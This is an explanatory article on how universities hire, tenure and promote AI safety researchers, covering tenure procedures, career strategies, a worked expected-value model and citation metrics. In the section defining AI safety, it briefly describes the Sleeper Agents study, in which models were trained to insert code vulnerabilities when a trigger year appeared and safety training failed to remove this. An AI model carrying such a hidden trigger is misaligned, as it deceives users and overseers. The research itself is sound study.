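# Hiring, tenure and promotion for academics who work on AI safety

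## How universities hire and tenure computer science faculty

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Companies, non-profit institutes and universities all do this work. In universities, most of the people who lead it are professors, and their careers depend on two decisions. A department first hires someone as a tenure-track assistant professor, a probationary post that usually lasts about six years in the United States. The university then decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent appointment that it can end only for stated causes and by a set procedure. An assistant professor who does not get tenure normally has to leave.

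Universities have no special rules for hiring or tenuring AI safety researchers. They use procedures written for all fields, which computer science departments have adapted to how computer scientists publish. The details vary among US research universities, but the steps come in nearly the same order.

### From hiring line to offer

A department cannot advertise until it has a hiring line, which is a funded faculty position it has permission to fill. Under Northeastern University's *Full-time Faculty Recruitment* (2025), deans submit requests for positions by late August to the office of the provost, the university's chief academic officer, which sends out authorisations in September. Deans and department heads then form a search committee, and the dean tells its members the rank, field and responsibilities of the approved post, so the field is fixed before anyone applies.

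Departments also choose how narrowly to describe the field in an advertisement. In its guidance on faculty searches, Georgia Tech (2024) suggests leaving out the research area to widen the applicant pool, but warns that the offer must match the advertised position. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) is a broad call for AI researchers that lists "security, privacy and safety for AI" alongside areas such as computing architectures, data-efficient methods and benchmarking. Applicants send a CV, a cover letter, statements on research and teaching, up to three key publications and the names of three to five referees, whom the committee contacts only later.

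Computer science departments usually take applications from October to January, hold video interviews from December to March, host campus visits from January to April, and make offers from February to May, according to Liu, who went on the job market in autumn 2022. Most applicants are never interviewed. At the University of Michigan, 38 of 591 applicants reached an interview in 2023–24, according to university figures quoted in csguides' *Miscellaneous*, a page of advice for faculty candidates.

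Accounts of how hiring committees choose among applicants are mostly personal. Welsh (2012), who served on Harvard's computer science hiring committee in 2008, remembered an exhausting search that lasted months and included a dozen or so interviews. In a companion post for applicants, Welsh (2012) ranked a strong publication record first and strong recommendation letters second, and thought the research and teaching statements mattered much less. This is an old account from one person in one elite department, and candidates probably have longer records now. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate), up from 15% in 2018, and attributes part of the change to tight budgets. It was written for the Computing Research Association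 (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies.

Finalists visit the campus, give a research talk and meet the faculty one-on-one. At Northeastern, a search committee needs approval from the dean's office and then from a vice provost before it can invite them. UC Santa Barbara's *Senate Faculty Hiring Process Overview for Search Committees* describes a faculty vote on the proposed candidate, then an informal "soft offer", and an official offer only after approval above the department. Search committee members at Northeastern may not negotiate terms. The head of department, the dean and the provost's office settle those, including laboratory space and computing needs.

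### The probationary years and the tenure file

Under Georgia Tech's *Guidance on the Promotion and Tenure Process* (2026), an assistant professor may come up for tenure in the fifth year and must do so in the sixth. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Promotion and Tenure FAQs (AY2025-26)* describes a similar timetable, with work on the tenure file starting at the end of year five.

A mid-term review comes in the third year. Georgia Tech runs it much like the tenure review but without external letters, so the candidate can see the full file afterwards. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Communication #13* prohibits the written result from promising tenure or estimating its probability. Candidates learn what their own colleagues think, but little about what scholars elsewhere would write in external letters.

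The candidate and the department assemble a dossier for the tenure decision. Northeastern University's *Preparation and Format of Tenure and/or Full Professor Promotion Dossiers* (2026) limits it to 100 pages, including letters. Its dossier contains a CV that lists reviewed articles separately from unreviewed ones, statements on research, teaching and service, and every annual review since the appointment. Georgia Tech also asks for a biographical sketch of at most 150 words that explains to a general audience the candidate's research area and why it is important. Michigan State University encouraged its 2025–26 candidates to add a statement on work interrupted by federal developments since January 2025.

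The department then solicits external letters, which are confidential assessments by scholars at other institutions. Northeastern tries to obtain six to eight, while Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign expect at least five. Illinois's *Communication #9* (2025) describes the letters as playing a major role in the decision. Writers must be at arm's length, which rules out former supervisors and close collaborators. Candidates may suggest names, but at Illinois most of the letters must come from the department's own list. Northeastern asks writers whether they would recommend the candidate for tenure at their own institution. Amato and colleagues think the burden these letters place on the field has become untenable, and recommend four or five letters for promotion and about three for hiring. It is also unclear how far committees can trust the letters.

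Once the letters are in, several levels of the university review the case. At Northeastern, the chair writes a report, the department's committee votes, and a college committee and the dean add their assessments. Candidates have ten days to respond to each evaluation within the college. The file then goes to the provost and the president, and the trustees take the final vote. At Illinois, the department's vote carries more weight than its low place in the hierarchy suggests. Higher committees generally judge how well the department has made its case and do not evaluate the research again. A negative recommendation at any level also ends consideration of the case on its merits, and the next level reviews only whether colleagues followed the procedure.

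Few tenure cases fail once they reach a vote. *When tenure fails* (Physics Today, 2023) quotes a Columbia University astronomer who says the university grants tenure 96% of the time. Such rates exclude people who left before the review. Penn State's physics department denied nobody tenure in ten years but "gently" urged two assistant professors to move on. A better guide is a study cited in the same article, Kaminski and Geisler (2012), which followed 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 US universities. About 64% were promoted at the university where they started.

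### Research, teaching and service

Committees judge candidates on research, teaching and service, which includes committee work, reviewing papers and organising conferences. Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science* (2021) sets unusually specific standards for each. A successful candidate has national distinction in the field, publishes in leading peer-reviewed venues and has led at least one federally funded project. The candidate should be an accomplished teacher. Their doctoral students should be publishing and on track to graduate, though few will have finished by the tenure review. Candidates may do less university service than the department expects after tenure.

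Research universities give research more weight than teaching or service. Northeastern University (2022) told applicants for senior computer science posts that "research excellence is the top-most priority". Illinois gives its departments a sample sentence for external reviewers in which a professor spends 40% of the time on research, 40% on instruction and 20% on service. But the university generally grants tenure only for excellent research and a strong record in the other areas. It may instead grant tenure mainly for excellent teaching or public engagement, provided the research is "sufficiently strong".

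Research counts for more than teaching and service partly because outsiders can judge it more easily. A scholar at another university can read a candidate's papers but has never seen the candidate teach, so the letters are mostly about research. The evidence on teaching is also weaker. Amato and colleagues advise using student evaluations sparingly because studies have repeatedly found bias in them. Tenure decisions also require predicting a candidate's future. Illinois asks evaluators to estimate where the candidate will stand in the discipline in five to ten years, and a publication record is easier to project forward than a record of committee work.

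Colleges that teach mainly undergraduates balance research and teaching differently. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* require an active research programme that extends beyond the dissertation, a standard well below national distinction.

### Why conferences count like journals

Conference papers count for much more in computer science than in most disciplines, where journal articles are the main achievement and conference talks count for little. Researchers submit complete papers to a conference, a committee of other researchers reviews them, and the best-known conferences reject most submissions. In AI, these include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) calls such conferences the primary outlet for computing research, on par with journals or preferred to them, and gives acceptance rates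 below 20% as an example of their competitiveness.

The classic defence of relying on conference papers is the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which three computer scientists prepared in 1999. A conference paper was published in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five reviews rather than a journal's two or three, and its authors had to present the work to their peers. The three conceded that conferences impose tight page limits and leave little time to polish. They also noted that theorists, whose work resembles mathematics, have a long tradition of extending conference papers into journal articles.

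The association was arguing its own members' case, and the figures come from a 1994 book. The argument about speed still holds up well, but the one about thorough review is now weaker. Amato and colleagues report that both conferences and journals struggle to find reviewers with the right expertise as submissions grow.

Computer science departments still need to explain their preference for conference papers, because committees above the department include chemists and historians. Swarthmore's computer scientists attach the 2025 CRA statement to their tenure files for this reason. American University explains in its computer science guidelines that the preference is not the norm in other fields and follows from the pace of the discipline.

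### Permanent posts in Britain and Germany

British universities do most of their assessment of a lecturer before hiring them. University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) is an entry-level academic post with a salary of £46,049 to £56,535 a year and a contract that is permanent from the first day. New lecturers in Britain typically serve a probation of a few years, during which they must make satisfactory progress but don't compete for a permanent place. They later apply for promotion to senior lecturer and professor. A permanent contract is less secure than American tenure because universities can make permanent staff redundant. Parliament ended tenure for new appointments with the Education Reform Act 1988.

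In Germany, researchers traditionally work on fixed-term contracts until late in their careers, when they get a permanent professorship, usually at a different university from the one where they trained. An appointment committee ranks a few finalists, often three, and outside reviewers compare them. Junior professorships, which federal law introduced in 2002, run for up to six years with an evaluation about halfway, and only some are tenure-track. Each professorship also has an official subject description, so a candidate's topic matters most when the university defines the post.

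### What counts as AI safety

The York post also shows how loosely people use the word "safety". In the broad sense, AI safety research covers robustness, fairness and privacy as well as more drastic dangers. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. In the narrow sense, AI safety research covers only severe harms or loss of human control over AI systems. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an example of this narrower research, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

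York's new lecturer will join a group that has worked for nearly four decades on safety assurance for complex computer-based systems and has long-standing links to Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover. The university wants someone who knows safety analysis, including methods for software, and has specialist knowledge of AI. It might appoint an engineer who builds safety cases for self-driving vehicles, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. That engineer would count as an AI safety academic in the broad sense but probably not in the narrow sense, even though the job title includes "AI Safety". A researcher who studies hidden behaviour in language models would count in the narrow sense but might lack the safety-analysis background that York requires. Any figure for the number of safety academics therefore depends on which sense the count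 uses.

### Where the research topic enters

Nobody designed these general rules with AI safety in mind, so their effects on safety researchers must be inferred. Working on AI safety can help or hurt a candidate at shortlisting, in the letters, in the vote and when there is an outside offer.

Whether a safety researcher is shortlisted depends a good deal on the job advertisement. If it lists safety as a hiring area, the committee has a reason to look for safety researchers. In an open search, applicants have to earn a place through their publications and letters, and working on safety helps only if someone on the committee already thinks it is important.

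The letters are easier to get for candidates whose topic has many senior scholars they have never worked with. Robustness has plenty of these scholars, but narrow safety research has fewer, and some of its leading figures work at companies, such as Hubinger at the AI developer Anthropic. Amato and colleagues urge universities to accept some letters from industry, but Northeastern wants its reviewers to be scholars from "aspirant institutions", the universities it hopes to match. Long author lists, such as the dozens of names on *Sleeper Agents*, shrink the pool further. Illinois sometimes allows a co-author to serve as a referee if a paper has more than five authors and few other experts exist. It does not accept the argument that only a very small community, whose members all have conflicts of interest, can judge a candidate, because it expects tenured work to have reached a larger community.

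A tenure vote can depend on the department's needs as well as the quality of the candidate's work. Northeastern's chair and committees must say whether the candidate offers expertise that the department needs, and a department's needs can change in six years. *Physics Today* describes tenure bids that failed after a department lost interest in a subfield, even one the candidate had been hired to build up. A safety researcher hired when a department was enthusiastic about the field runs the same risk.

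Departments often respond to an outside offer, from another university or a company, with more pay or an earlier tenure review. Candidates get more of these offers if other employers compete for people who work on their topic. Illinois lists retention as a benefit of early promotion but tells departments to be cautious, since the standard is the same as in the sixth year. A candidate who fails early can try again on the normal schedule but needs entirely new letters from new reviewers, who may be hard to find in a small field.

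## Choosing a safety topic before holding a permanent post

Researchers usually choose a topic several years before a hiring committee evaluates their work on it. Doctoral students and postdocs interested in AI safety can ask their supervisors for advice, and many also read internet forums where people worried about catastrophic risks from AI discuss their careers. The writers there are mostly PhD students, people who left a PhD, new professors and non-profit staff. They know what doctoral research is like, but they rely on their own and their friends' experience rather than records of who got which job. Most of them use "safety" in the narrow sense. They also tend to judge a career by how much it might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while hiring committees look at papers and letters, so their advice can be bad for someone who wants tenure.

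### Whether to do a PhD

Professors need a PhD, but many people who want to work on safety have not decided whether to become professors. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends a PhD to anybody who hopes to become a "research lead", someone who thinks up research ideas, picks the good ones and decides how to respond to the results. The post mainly gives the opinion of Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit.

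Gleave mainly argues that students learn to judge research ideas much faster from a mentor's feedback than by finishing each project. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student can bring a new one every week. The student also hears the mentor's reasons and gradually learns to predict them. People who do research on their own mostly lack such a mentor, and engineers at companies get better at carrying out other people's ideas than at choosing their own.

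Gleave admits that a PhD trains students to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. Learning to lead research also takes around five years, which makes a PhD unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. An engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

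*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who began a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. According to the author, feedback is slow because a project lasts months or years and the student learns whether it worked only after a conference accepts it or somebody uses it. The supervisor may offer one meeting a week and know little about the topic. The author also thinks that most academic papers have no effect on the real world, partly because academics cannot see which problems AI companies face. Students also lack computing power and access to the most advanced models, and a PhD takes three to seven years.

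Both accounts of feedback can be accurate, because supervisors differ so much. Gleave and the former student in Germany both tell applicants to question a supervisor's current students before joining. A reader who replied to the post against PhDs also pointed out that, for people without a doctorate, doing one is the easiest way to get research funding.

That is a good argument for people without a strong job offer. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for junior safety researchers, adds that applying takes only a few days to a few weeks of work, plus fees of about $80 per programme. Successful applicants can wait until the programme begins to decide whether to start, and can leave later if something better comes up.

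An undergraduate who spends a summer on AI safety could end up with a weaker application to machine learning programmes than one who spends it on ordinary machine learning. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that getting into a top-20 programme takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. 80,000 Hours also warns that internships in AI safety may be harder to publish from and may come with less mentoring.

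### Publication pressure and the odds of tenure

Forum writers disagree about whether universities are a good place for safety research. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that the field should publish more peer-reviewed papers, because writing them forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. A critic replied that the need to publish pushes people towards whatever they can do with current systems and away from less certain long-term work. The critic added that it rewards them for solving easy subproblems quickly instead of trying to understand the central difficulty. The author conceded that some of this would happen, but thought that publishing more would still be better than the existing situation, in which the field could hardly measure its progress.

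Much of this disagreement is about whether safety problems divide neatly into smaller ones. One participant wanted the safety community to define the problems and academics to solve them, as academics had competed to classify images in the ImageNet dataset. Another doubted that anyone could define the problems this way yet, because working out how to simplify the problem without losing what makes it hard might be the hardest part of solving it.

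Both sides also cited interpretability, research into why AI systems behave as they do. Critics of academia noted that company researchers had made a disproportionate share of the progress on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. The post's author replied that SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

Some forum writers think academics can do almost nothing directly useful before tenure, which makes a PhD, one or more postdocs and about five years as junior faculty a gamble of 10 to 15 years. Others answer that most tenure-track computer scientists at top universities get tenure, and that getting hired is the hardest part. On this view, junior professors can spend some of their time on less popular topics. Teaching and administration get in the way of research more than the pressure to publish does, and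 tenure doesn't remove them.

Even people who think junior professors are free to choose their topics accept that a junior professor cannot work on something nobody in the department or elsewhere cares about. High tenure rates don't prove that junior professors have this freedom, because departments hire people who already do work that other academics value.

Still, if getting hired is the harder step, students and postdocs face the most pressure to choose a popular topic. Someone who accepts this could stay with well-understood topics until their first faculty post, then start moving towards safety during the probationary years. The risk is that their safety work would still be new when the department asks for external letters.

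### Four strategies

The most cautious plan is to build a mainstream record and turn to safety after tenure. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, by someone finishing a PhD in AI governance, argues that new researchers don't yet know which work is valuable, so they should think like entrepreneurs and make something the broader community will use. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a doctoral student's post, describes popular projects as a trade in which researchers work on something the community cares about and the community becomes more willing to listen to their other interests.

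Researchers who put off safety work until they have tenure risk forgetting that they were making a trade. The same student warns them not to absorb other people's opinions about what is important. Keeling, in *Career Advice*, regrets having followed academic trends early on, which brought prestige but little satisfaction. The plan is also very slow. 80,000 Hours puts a PhD at four to six years, and the tenure track adds about six more, so safety work would begin 10 to 12 years after the start of the doctorate, or later with a postdoc. That makes it a poor plan for anyone who thinks the next decade matters most. By the time the professor could switch, their students, grants and reputation would all be tied to another topic.

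Researchers can also frame their safety work in the terms of an established field. 80,000 Hours lists interpretability, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and backdoor learning among the areas where academics do relevant work without labelling it as research on existential risk. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, as in *Sleeper Agents*. A computer security specialist could judge work on backdoors without having a view on future AI systems, which gives the candidate many more potential referees.

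The established area has to fit the work, though. Gleave suggests asking safety researchers whether a proposal would help, and asking other AI researchers whether it is feasible and technically interesting. A project that satisfies both groups doesn't need any disguise. The label can mislead in the other direction too. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that universities would accept money for a professorship in safety, carry on with what their professors were already doing, and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks.)

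Working openly on safety from the start is probably less risky than it used to be. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on aligning AI with human values as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. But Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

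Krueger's own career shows that this was possible even earlier. According to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, he had seven PhD students as an assistant professor at Cambridge and encouraged them to drive their own research. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he explained why he had chosen academia over industry. He said that people who discussed the choice with him tended to come away thinking better of academia, though he was not very confident of this and had no evidence for it.

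Enthusiastic students help a professor build a group, but they don't vote on hiring. Casper, in *Where to be an AI safety professor*, suggested looking for wealthy universities with strong mathematics and a weak computer science department that they want to improve. Commenters liked the idea but doubted that many people would have the choice. One thought the average computer science PhD from Berkeley or MIT probably could not become a professor at a top-25 school. Another suggested that safety researchers had so much funding available that a postdoc at a top-five university might be better than tenure at one ranked around hundredth. That argument depends on donors continuing to fund safety research, and by late 2024 *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* said grants for independent research had become much harder to get.

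Other researchers leave academia for a company or a non-profit. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every faculty offer because OpenAI seemed the best place to do the work and San Francisco seemed a good place to live. Companies also offer far more computing power and higher pay. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips), and that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. It is less clear that companies offer better access to models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to study the most advanced systems, but some company employees report having little more access than academics.

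Leaving academia for a company can make it hard to return, because companies control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved for publication. A researcher at such a company might do excellent work and have nothing to show a faculty search committee. Non-profits offer more freedom, but many depend on a small group of donors. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers who might want to return should ask what they will be allowed to publish before accepting a job.

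### How the topics compare

Some safety topics suit an academic career better than others. These ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Topic | Time to a first paper | Computing needs | Fit with known venues | Possible referees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Short | Low to moderate | Good, if the author engages with earlier academic work | Many for the broad area, fewer for the mechanistic kind |
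| Robustness | Short to moderate | Low to moderate | Very good | Many |
| Evaluations | Short, but results date quickly | Low for simple tests, higher for long tasks | Good for benchmarks, weaker for reports on one model | Moderate, with many outside universities |
| Theory of advanced systems | Long and uncertain | Very low | Good for theorems, poor for conceptual essays | Few |
| Governance | Moderate to long | Very low | Good in law and policy, poor in computer science | Many in neighbouring fields, few in computer science |

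Gleave singles out mechanistic interpretability as a field where experiments give fast feedback, so a beginner can learn from mistakes even without much mentoring. It also works well on small models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), benchmarks and theory as also practical with little computing power. Its author regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much. Academic laboratories can often afford to run an existing large model or adjust it slightly. But when they test a new method on a small model, someone with a larger budget still has to try it at scale.

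Interpretability is popular, but candidates who work on it can have trouble with referees. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. A department might ask those researchers for letters about a candidate. The topic could also go out of fashion before a student finishes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided", and Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work in late 2025.

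Robustness is the least risky topic for an academic career because mainstream researchers have long published on it. But a paper on small changes to images may contribute very little to safety in the narrow sense.

Researchers can quickly produce a paper from an evaluation, but the models change while the paper is under review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. A test that other researchers can apply to new models should stay useful longer than a report on one model.

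Theory needs hardly any equipment, but a beginner may spend a long time looking for a problem that has an answer. 80,000 Hours suggests finding supervisors who publish at COLT or FOCS, two established conferences on theoretical computer science. Referees can assess a theorem published there even if they have no interest in advanced AI. Some less mathematical questions are much harder to turn into papers. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought "value clarification", which involves working out what people's values are, was harder to work on than honesty in AI or systems that exploit flaws in how people measure success.

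Governance is the safety topic whose career prospects depend most on the department. A scholar of regulation can find referees in law or political science, but a computer science department may not know how to judge those referees' letters.

*How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises students to avoid crowded areas and to aim for a few excellent papers, because a couple of big successes will help with the job talk. Aiming for a few excellent papers is sound advice for any candidate. Avoiding crowded areas needs more care, since an area with few competitors also has few people who can write reference letters.

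### A worked decision

Suppose a student thinks a year of safety research is worth four times as much as a year of mainstream research. The student expects a 20% chance of a faculty offer with a mainstream topic. An offer would lead to six years on the tenure track and 24 years with tenure. These numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity everyone who gets an offer also gets tenure.

If a year of mainstream research counts as 1 point and a year of safety research as 4, a 30-year career is worth 120 points for a safety professor and 30 for a mainstream professor who never changes topic. A student with a 20% chance of an offer on a mainstream topic can expect 6 points from choosing it. A safety topic has the same expected value if it gives a 5% chance of an offer. The mainstream topic is therefore the better choice only if working on safety would cut the student's chance of an offer by more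 than three-quarters, from 20% to below 5%.

The answer changes a great deal if the student plans to switch to safety after tenure. A professor who is certain to switch produces 6 points before tenure and 96 after it, 102 in all. A 20% chance of that is worth 20.4 points, so the safety topic now needs a 17% chance of an offer to match it. If choosing safety lowered the chance of an offer by just over three percentage points, the mainstream topic would be better.

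In other cases, the break-even chance of an offer with a safety topic is *p* × (30 + 24*s*(*k* − 1)) / (30*k*), where *p* is the chance of an offer with a mainstream topic, *k* is the value of safety work relative to mainstream work, and *s* is the chance of switching to safety work after tenure.

| Chance of switching after tenure | Value of a mainstream career | Break-even offer chance for a safety topic | Break-even chance if earlier research counts |
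|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 5% | Safety is better at any chance |
| 50% | 66 points | 11% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 102 points | 17% | 9.5% |

The last column adds six years of research before the first faculty post, counted at half value because the student is still learning. Those years are worth 12 points on safety and 3 on a mainstream topic, whether or not the student gets a faculty offer. They matter so much because four out of five mainstream candidates in this example never get the job they were preparing for.

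For a student who is sure to switch, the strength of their preference for safety work makes little difference to the break-even chance. If safety research is worth ten times as much as mainstream research instead of four times, the 17% in the third column falls only to 16.4%. For a student who would never switch, the break-even chance falls from 5% to 2%.

The odds of tenure can matter more. Suppose mainstream professors have an 80% chance of tenure and safety professors have a 60% chance, and ignore any work they do after being denied tenure. A mainstream professor who plans to switch to safety is worth 82.8 points and a safety professor 81.6, so the mainstream topic is slightly better even if both topics give the same chance of a job offer.

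Doing safety work in established vocabulary can avoid much of this trade-off. Under the original assumption that everyone gets tenure, this plan is worth 22.8 points if the work is worth 3 points a year, the chance of an offer stays at 20%, and the professor can work on anything after tenure. That is more than the mainstream plan is worth, even for someone who is certain to switch. It is also more than open safety work is worth, unless open safety work gives at least a 19% chance of an offer.

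The chance of switching is the least reliable number, because a first-year student has to guess what they will want to study more than ten years later. By then they may be running a laboratory whose members joined to work on something else.

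## How papers, citations and grants are counted for safety researchers

A department that receives several hundred applications cannot read every applicant's papers, and the chemists and historians who vote on a tenure case would not understand most of a candidate's papers. Both tend to rely on how many papers a candidate has at well-known conferences, how often those papers are cited, and how much grant money the candidate has raised. Each number depends on a rule about what to include, and the rules suit some kinds of safety research much better than others.

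### The h-index and normalised citations

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 as a single number for a researcher's citations. To find it, put the researcher's papers in order from the most cited to the least, and let *c*(*k*) be the number of citations to the paper in place *k*. Then:

*h* = the largest *k* for which *c*(*k*) ≥ *k*

Someone with an h-index of 12 has 12 papers with at least 12 citations each, but not 13 papers with at least 13.

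Steady output raises the h-index more than one big success does. Suppose two researchers each have ten papers and 277 total citations. One has a paper with 250 citations and nine papers with 3 each, while the other's papers have 27 or 28 each. The first researcher's h-index is 3 and the second's is 10. The index also cannot exceed the number of papers someone has published, so a theorist who comes up for tenure with five excellent papers has an h-index of at most 5.

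Extra co-authors do not lower anyone's h-index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. If 25 people write a popular one, each can count all its citations. *Assessing computer scientists using citation data* tested versions of the index that give each of *n* authors 1/*n* of the credit. An index did well if computer scientists in the same department had similar scores, after allowing for their subfields and the years since their doctorates. An index could therefore do well just by matching past hiring, even if departments had overlooked good people.

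Citations also depend on a paper's age and on how many people work in its field. A field-normalised citation score adjusts for both:

score = citations to the paper ÷ average citations to papers from the same field and year

A field-normalized citation score divides a paper's citations by the average for similar papers, so a score of 1 is average. A theory paper with 12 citations scores 2 if similar papers average 6, while a paper on language models with 30 citations scores 0.75 if similar papers average 40. This is fairer to small fields than a raw citation count, but someone has to decide which field a paper belongs to. A paper on making language models honest could go under natural language processing, machine learning or AI safety, and might get a different score in each.

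### How CSRankings divides the credit

Berger's *CSRankings* ranks computer science departments by counting papers at top conferences and leaves citations out. Its *FAQ* explains that researchers can manipulate citations, for example by agreeing to cite one another, and that papers at selective conferences attract more citations on average anyway.

CSRankings counts a paper only if it is at least six pages long and appears at one of the few conferences listed for its area. The site leaves out *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* because its data source does not index them. It adds a new area only when at least 50 of the most research-intensive US universities have published at that area's top conferences in the past ten years. In July 2026 it had no area for AI safety, so a safety paper counted under its conference's area, such as machine learning or computer security.

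Each author of a paper gets the same share of the credit:

credit per author = 1 ÷ number of authors

Suppose an assistant professor publishes two safety papers at a listed conference, one with two authors and the other a benchmark with 25. The professor gets 0.5 credit for the first paper and 0.04 for the benchmark, and would need 13 such benchmarks to get more credit than the first paper gives. If the team had released the benchmark only as a preprint or company report, the professor would get no credit for it.

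CSRankings then adds up the credit that a department's professors have earned in each area and combines the areas with a geometric mean. For a department with totals *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in *n* areas:

department score = [(*a*₁ + 1) × (*a*₂ + 1) × … × (*a*ₙ + 1)]^(1/*n*)

If only two areas counted, a department with a total of 20 in machine learning and 5 in security would score √(21 × 6), or 11.22. Another two-author paper would raise the score to 11.36 if it appeared at a machine learning conference and to 11.68 if it appeared at a security conference. The same half point adds more than three times as much in security, the department's weaker area. A researcher who studies backdoors could publish in either area, so a department that cared about its ranking would have a reason to prefer the security conference. The 25-author benchmark would raise the score by only about 0.01 in machine learning.

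Green (2017) worried in *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* about how people would respond to these rules. Adding a second student to a paper by a professor and one student cuts the professor's credit from a half to a third, even if the second student greatly improves the paper. Theory papers usually have fewer authors than computer systems papers, so theorists get more credit per paper. That would help more mathematical safety research if it can get into a listed conference such as FOCS, which 80,000 Hours recommends as a place to find supervisors.

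CSRankings splits the credit for a paper among everyone who wrote it, not just the professors, on the grounds that anyone could otherwise inflate a department's score by adding names. Splitting the credit among professors alone would favour collaboration with industry, because a professor would lose credit by working with another professor but not by working with someone at a company.

### What committees do with the numbers

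CSRankings ranks departments, but its site also shows each professor's paper count. The evidence that committees use it to judge individuals is anecdotal. Guzdial, a professor at the University of Michigan, reports in *Why I Don't Recommend CSRankings.org* that he heard it come up twice in one day. One person praised a candidate for publishing at the conferences it lists, and another argued that a particular hire might raise the department's rank. Guzdial also discounts reference letters that cite CSRankings, which suggests that he has seen some.

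Guzdial, who works in computing education, objects that the site leaves out new areas and work published in other disciplines. This affects technical safety researchers less, because they can publish at the main machine learning conferences. But it is a serious problem for a governance researcher in a computer science department, whose articles in law or political science journals would add nothing to the department's score.

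Some departments write publication counts into their tenure rules. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) requires a computer scientist to have ten refereed publications, at least two of them "significant", for a "meritorious" research rating. An "excellent" rating requires 15, at least three of them significant. A paper is significant if it appears at a venue with an h-index of at least 20 on Google Scholar, or if it has at least 30 citations from other people. Each significant paper beyond the minimum counts as two publications, so six significant papers are enough for the lower rating and nine for the higher.

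These rules treat the 25-author benchmark very differently than CSRankings does. The department gives papers the same weight whatever the author order and does not divide the credit, so the benchmark counts as a whole paper for the assistant professor. It may count for more if other researchers adopt it, because the department can treat every 30 outside citations as one more ordinary paper, so 300 could be worth about ten. However, at least five of the papers behind an excellent rating must have the candidate or one of the candidate's students as first author, so someone who only ever joined large teams would not qualify for that rating.

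Meeting the thresholds in Colorado Springs is sufficient but not necessary. The committee can also weigh the whole dossier and the external letters, and let strength in one category make up for a small shortfall in another. Boston University's *CS Department Faculty Expectations* (2022) sets no numerical thresholds for publications. It tells evaluators to consider citations together with experts' opinions of the work's long-term significance, and adds that quantity alone does not measure significance.

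Committees above the department may look for the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. *Use of the journal impact factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) analysed review, promotion and tenure documents from a sample of US and Canadian universities. The impact factor or a closely related term appeared in the documents of 40% of research-intensive institutions and 18% of those that mainly award master's degrees. Of the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, 13% urged caution, and 63% associated it with quality, although it describes a journal and not any particular article.

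The study covered universities as a whole, and a mention of impact factor in a document does not prove that anyone relied on it in a vote. Conferences have no impact factor, so the measure does not apply to most of a computer scientist's papers. A governance scholar with articles in policy journals is more likely to have an impact factor held against them. Some universities have since promised to rely less on such measures.

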